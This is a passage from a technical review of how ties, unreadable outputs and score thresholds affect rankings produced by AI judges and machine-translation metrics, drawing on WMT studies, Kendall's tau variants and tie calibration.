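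The study's main question was whether a second judge from another company can confirm a result when no human votes are available. Human votes showed a statistically significant winner in 23 of the 33 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of these and made the same error on the other, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna reached a significant result in 14 pairs and matched the voters in seven. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku or Flash-Lite removed most of its errors but left a result for only eight of the 23 pairs.

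Collecting more verdicts did not correct for differences between a judge's preferences and the voters'. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reproduced the human result with 25 verdicts per pair in 22 of the 23 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more in eight. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to do so in 6, 8 and 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts. These results do not show which judge was right about answer quality. When Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all picked a winner, all three opposed the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. The judges may share a bias, or the single voter may have made an unusual choice.

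### Unreadable verdicts recorded as ties

Some scoring rules also turn unusable judge output into ties. Han and Kim left a comparison out of a judge's results if either of the judge's two verdicts on it was unreadable or missing. But when they combined all five judges by majority vote, they recorded a tie if no judge had cast a usable vote for either model. Feng and colleagues' stricter voting rule makes no decision when the most common outcome is a tie or an invalid output, so a judge that finds the answers equal has the same effect as one that fails to respond properly.

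In Han and Kim's study, at most four of each judge's 10,000 responses were unreadable, but the rate can be much higher. In Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable until the study required a fixed output format. Ayyagari excluded these verdicts. Counting them as half-wins would have given a model that won 70% of the readable verdicts a score of 65%. In an extreme case from Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash failed on 96% of its DevBench comparisons. Recording those failures as ties would have put every model within two points of 50%.

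Such failures can also change a ranking if they affect some models more than others. One cause Shi and colleagues list is text too long for the judge to process. If a model writes long answers, more of its comparisons could fail, and counting them as ties would shift its score toward 50% more than other models' scores.

### A worst-case check on order-dependent results

An analyst can test whether verdicts that change with presentation order matter by counting them all against the leading model. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a benchmark of research ideas. Four language models each read 200 groups of related papers and, for each group, proposed an experiment and a result that would prove the idea wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared all six pairs of proposals for each group, in both orders.

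The AI judge picked the same winner both times in 950 of the 1,200 cases. In the other 250, its verdict depended on the order or included at least one tie. The main ranking excludes these 250 cases and places GPT-5.2 first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the higher-ranked model's results for each pair.

| Pair | Wins | Losses | Unresolved | Score with half-wins | Score in the worst case |
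|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 38 | 72 | 126–74 | 90–110 |
| GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 | 154 | 7 | 39 | 173.5–26.5 | 154–46 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 180 | 4 | 16 | 188–12 | 180–20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 | 143 | 18 | 39 | 162.5–37.5 | 143–57 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 166 | 11 | 23 | 177.5–22.5 | 166–34 |
| GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93 | 46 | 61 | 123.5–76.5 | 93–107 |

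Counting the 250 unresolved cases as half-wins preserves the ranking, and all 10,000 resamples of the data gave the same order. In the worst case, where every unresolved case goes to the trailing model, two direct comparisons reverse, one between the top two models and one between the bottom two. A lead can reverse only if the unresolved cases outnumber the difference between wins and losses. GPT-5.2's lead of 52 over Sonnet could reverse because 72 cases are unresolved, but its lead of 147 over GLM-5 could not, with only 39 unresolved. The two closest pairs also account for more than half of the unresolved cases, so the uncertainty is concentrated in the comparisons that are easiest to reverse.

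The two reversals are possible but unlikely. Sonnet would have to win at least 63 of the 72 unresolved cases (88%) to overtake GPT-5.2 in their direct comparison, but it won only 30% of the resolved ones. DeepSeek would have to win 55 of 61 (90%) against GLM-5, but it won 33% of the resolved ones. A second judge, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, left 220 cases unresolved and produced the same ranking.

Reversing a direct comparison does not necessarily reverse the overall ranking either. Every pair met 200 times, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models by their total wins. The harshest assumption tested is that the lower-ranked model wins every unresolved case. Sonnet then gains against GPT-5.2 but loses ground against the two models below it. The totals are 424 for GPT-5.2, 419 for Sonnet, 196 for GLM-5 and 161 for DeepSeek, so the original order holds.

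A harsher test would count all of one model's unresolved cases as wins for that model. Sonnet would then have 481 wins and pass GPT-5.2, which has 424 without counting any unresolved cases. DeepSeek could also pass GLM-5, by 161 wins to 118. But GLM-5 could not pass Sonnet under any assignment, because it can reach at most 257 wins and Sonnet already has 347.

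## How close two scores must be to count as a tie

Some judges score each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins. Swapping the order of the answers therefore can't create a tie. Ties occur only when the scores match, and how often that happens depends largely on the scale. If a judge gives a 7 to 30% of answers, an 8 to 40% and a 9 to 30%, two answers picked at random tie 34% of the time. A program that scores to several decimal places almost never produces a tie.

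An analyst can create ties by setting a threshold, a score gap below which two answers count as equal. The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice between the half-win rule and dropping ties. A threshold changes which comparisons count as wins and losses, so it can reverse which of two models leads, whereas switching between the two rules can't. Suppose a model outscores a baseline by 1 point on 60 prompts and trails it by 5 points on another 40. If every gap counts, its win rate is 60%. If a 1-point gap counts as a tie, it has no wins, 60 ties and 40 losses, so its win rate is 30% under the half-win rule.

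### How versions of Kendall's correlation treat ties

Researchers in machine translation worked on this problem before it became important for chatbots. Each year WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, tests metrics, which are programs that score translations. Experts mark the errors in several translations of each sentence, typically deducting 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. The organisers then check whether each metric ranks the translations as the experts did.

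*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that in the 2022 English-to-German data, the experts gave equal scores to 53% of pairs, and in three-quarters of those ties neither translation had an error. Metric-X, which outputs decimal scores, gave equal scores to 0.7% of pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a score, did so for 69.6%, and MaTESe, which marks errors as the experts do, for 71.9%.

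WMT had long used Kendall's tau to measure agreement, but in several versions. Let C be the number of pairs that the metric and the experts put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. Let M be the number of pairs that only the metric ties, H the number that only the experts tie, and B the number that both tie.

| Version | Years at WMT | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 version | 2010–12, 2017–20 | (C − D − M) / (C + D + M) |
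| 2013 version | 2013 | (C − D) / (C + D) |
| 2014 version | 2014–16 | (C − D) / (C + D + M) |
| Tau-b | 2021–22 | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + M)) |

The 2010 version penalizes a metric's tie as heavily as a wrong order. The 2013 version drops ties, so it is equivalent to MT-Bench's S2 on a different scale, where 85% agreement becomes 0.70. None of the formulas includes B, the number of correctly predicted ties, so a metric gets no credit for them.

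Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations that have human error scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1. It reproduces all six ties and gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It misses every tie and gets nine pairs right. Under the first three versions in the table, the second metric scores a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78. Under tau-b, they score almost equally, with 0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

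A metric's developers could exploit these formulas. Under the 2010 version, breaking MaTESe's ties at random would raise its correlation from −0.46 to about 0.15, because about half of the random choices would give the right order. Tau-b can instead reward extra ties, because it is undefined when a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. Developers could therefore raise a metric's average by making it give tied scores on the hardest sentences. MaTESe averaged 0.281 and Metric-X 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X averaged 0.296.

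### Pairwise accuracy and tie calibration

Deutsch and colleagues proposed replacing tau with pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs on which the metric and the experts give the same verdict:

accuracy = (C + B) / (C + D + H + M + B)

Pairwise accuracy can count a tie as a third possible verdict, as MT-Bench's S1 does. But a metric with decimal scores almost never gives two outputs the same score, so it gets nearly every pair that humans tied wrong. On the English-to-German data, Metric-X had an accuracy of 32.5%, while a dummy metric that tied every pair had 53.4%.

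To make the comparison fairer, Deutsch and colleagues added a procedure called tie calibration. It searches for the threshold that gives each metric its highest accuracy. The threshold resembles the one in Rao and Kupper's model, but it applies to recorded scores instead of a judge's impressions. The procedure sorts the pairs by score gap, raises the threshold from zero one gap at a time, and recalculates the accuracy at each step. Here is an invented example with six pairs:

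| Pair | Score gap | Human verdict | Correct if gaps up to this size are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | Tie | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | Lower-scored translation is better | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | Tie | 5 of 6 |
| 4 | 0.07 | Higher-scored translation is better | 4 of 6 |
| 5 | 0.12 | Higher-scored translation is better | 3 of 6 |
| 6 | 0.30 | Higher-scored translation is better | 2 of 6 |

With a threshold of zero, the metric is right only on pairs 4, 5 and 6. Raising the threshold to 0.01 makes pair 1 a correct tie. At 0.02, pair 2 changes from a wrong winner to a wrong tie, so the number of correct pairs stays the same. At 0.04, pair 3 becomes correct, and raising the threshold further starts to turn correct winners into ties. The search therefore returns 0.04. If the experts had called pair 4 a tie, it would have returned 0.07.

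The last row shows that a large enough threshold ties every pair, which gives an accuracy equal to the human tie rate, so no metric can score lower after calibration. A threshold also doesn't sort translations into groups of equals. With a threshold of 1, a score of 2 ties with 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie with each other.

The choice of statistic greatly changed the ranking of the 18 metrics on the English-to-German data, as these five show:

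| Metric | Tau-b | 2010 version | Accuracy without calibration | Accuracy with calibration | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 4th | 1st | 11th (32.5%) | 1st (60.5%) | 0.04 |
| COMET-22 | 5th | 2nd | 12th (32.5%) | 3rd (59.4%) | 0.11 |
| MaTESe | 2nd | 16th | 1st (58.2%) | 4th (58.2%) | 0 |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 1st | 15th | 3rd (56.7%) | 6th (57.3%) | 4 |
| Dummy that always ties | 17th | 18th | 4th (53.4%) | 18th (53.4%) | 0 |

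Calibration moved the dummy metric from fourth place to last, although its accuracy did not change. The metrics use different scales, so their thresholds cannot be compared.

### Objections to fitting the threshold on the test data

WMT adopted calibrated accuracy in 2023, alongside other measures. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) report in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* that the organisers used it in 2024 for all three tests on individual segments, which are sentences or short passages. The organisers kept it in 2025. Lavie (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did well that year at ranking whole translation systems, but older metrics with access to a reference translation beat them on individual segments. WMT (2026) has reorganised the competition, and its first task is now to find and mark errors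 in each segment.

When human ties are very common, calibrated accuracy hardly separates the metrics. The 2024 test included a deliberately uninformative metric that used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a segment the same score. Its accuracy for English-to-Spanish translation therefore equaled the human tie rate, 68.0%. The best of the 26 metrics reached 68.9%.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) objected in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that fitting the threshold on the test data favours metrics with continuous scores. They added tiny random noise to the coarse scores of the metric GEMBA-MQM. The noise broke ties but was too small to reverse the order of any other pair, so a fair test should not have ranked the noisy copy higher. With all human ties removed from the Chinese-to-English data, the noisy copy would have ranked second and the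 original second to last. The noisy copy's advantage shrank as human ties became more common.

The noisy copy scores higher because its threshold can either restore the original metric's ties, if set just above the noise, or leave many of them broken at random, if set lower. Suppose people also tie on a share h of the pairs that the metric ties. Keeping the metric's ties gets h of those pairs right, and breaking them at random gets (1 − h)/2 right. Random tie-breaking therefore raises accuracy whenever h is below one third, even though it adds no information about quality.

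Using separate data to fit the threshold only partly solves the problem. Perrella and colleagues held out a fifth of the test set for fitting and varied the share of human ties in it. The metrics' ranking changed with that share, and continuous metrics did worse when it was far from the share in the remaining data. Perrella and colleagues still preferred held-out data, because the threshold then can't be fitted to the same ties used to test the metric.

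Deutsch and colleagues had found a similar problem when they applied thresholds from the 2021 data to the 2022 data and vice versa. For the metric BLEURT-20, the English-to-German threshold differed by 0.03 between the years, and using the other year's value changed accuracy by a relative 2% or so. The Chinese-to-English threshold transferred poorly, probably because human ties had risen from 23% to 41% of pairs. They still considered it fair to fit the threshold on the test data when the aim is to compare metrics.

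The fitted threshold is also uncertain, which complicates significance tests. Freitag and colleagues tested differences between metrics by repeatedly shuffling the metrics' results. Refitting both thresholds after every shuffle would have taken a great deal of computation, so they kept the original ones and found this a reasonable approximation.

Calibrated accuracy also ignores the size of a difference. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) raised this objection in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* and proposed a measure that needs no threshold. It takes every pair of translations of the same segment and calculates the Pearson correlation between their differences in human scores and their differences in metric scores. Two translations with equal scores have a difference of zero.

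On the 2023 English-to-German data, this measure ranked two further rounds of human ratings first and second, while calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth, behind some automatic metrics. On the 2024 data, a metric that was given the translation but not the source text fell from sixth to sixteenth. The drop is reassuring because such a metric can measure fluency but not whether the translation preserves the meaning. However, a single extreme score can distort the correlation.

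### Ties from an AI judge's coarse scores

Tie calibration is also used in tests of AI judges. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, had people and GPT-4 rate chat models' answers from 1 to 3. On the English tasks, people gave equal ratings to 55.7% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so for 52.4% when it had a reference answer. GPT-4's fitted threshold was zero, so calibration added no ties. However, two judges with similar tie rates can still tie different pairs. GPT-4's pairwise accuracy was 81% with reference answers and 62% without.

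The researchers fitted one threshold per metric across all tasks. On one task, people gave every answer the lowest rating, so a threshold fitted to that task alone could have been as wide as the whole scale.

More recent evidence comes from best-of-N selection, in which a system generates several answers to one prompt and a judge picks the best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference, a quality score already stored with each answer. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

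To test whether GPT-5 could tell the tied answers apart, Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs directly, with a tie option. The tie rate fell from 59.8% under separate scoring to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores had tied but one answer was better according to the reference. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it named a winner in 97.9% of the pairs and was right in 78.5%.

GPT-5's choices would have matched the reference only about half the time if the tied answers had been equally good or if it had been unable to tell them apart. Its accuracy also rose with the difference in reference scores, from 66.3% for small differences to 94.1% for large ones. Many of the ties therefore came from coarse scoring. For example, a judge that rounds to the nearest five gives 85 to both an answer worth 83 and one worth 87. The published counts imply that about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs tied under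 separate scoring, but the reference scores tied on only about one in eight of those.

Direct comparison does not always improve selection. In a smaller test with four answers per prompt, Landesberg had judges compare all six possible pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible improvement with these comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 68.6% and 79.8%. Averaging five scores for each answer also makes the scale finer, but breaking a tie helps only if the extra detail reflects quality. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging cut the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

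### Choosing and reporting a threshold

Before fitting a threshold, an analyst should compare the judge's tie rate with that of people, because a threshold can merge different scores but can't separate equal ones. A threshold could help Metric-X, which tied on 0.7% of pairs while people tied on 53%. Landesberg's judge already tied about four times as often as the reference, so it needs finer scores or direct comparisons instead.

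If the judge ties too rarely, the analyst can fit a threshold to human judgments. Those judgments usually have to come from answers outside the ranking, because analysts use an AI judge to avoid collecting human verdicts on every answer. The outside answers should come from similar prompts and models of similar quality, so that people judge them tied about as often as they would the ranked answers. The analyst should fix the threshold before computing the ranking, to avoid choosing one that favours a particular model.

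The published result should include the threshold, the scoring scale and the resulting tie rate, along with the rankings at a threshold of zero and at a few values around the fitted threshold. In the example at the start of this section, readers would then see that counting 1-point gaps as ties moves the model from 60% to 30%.
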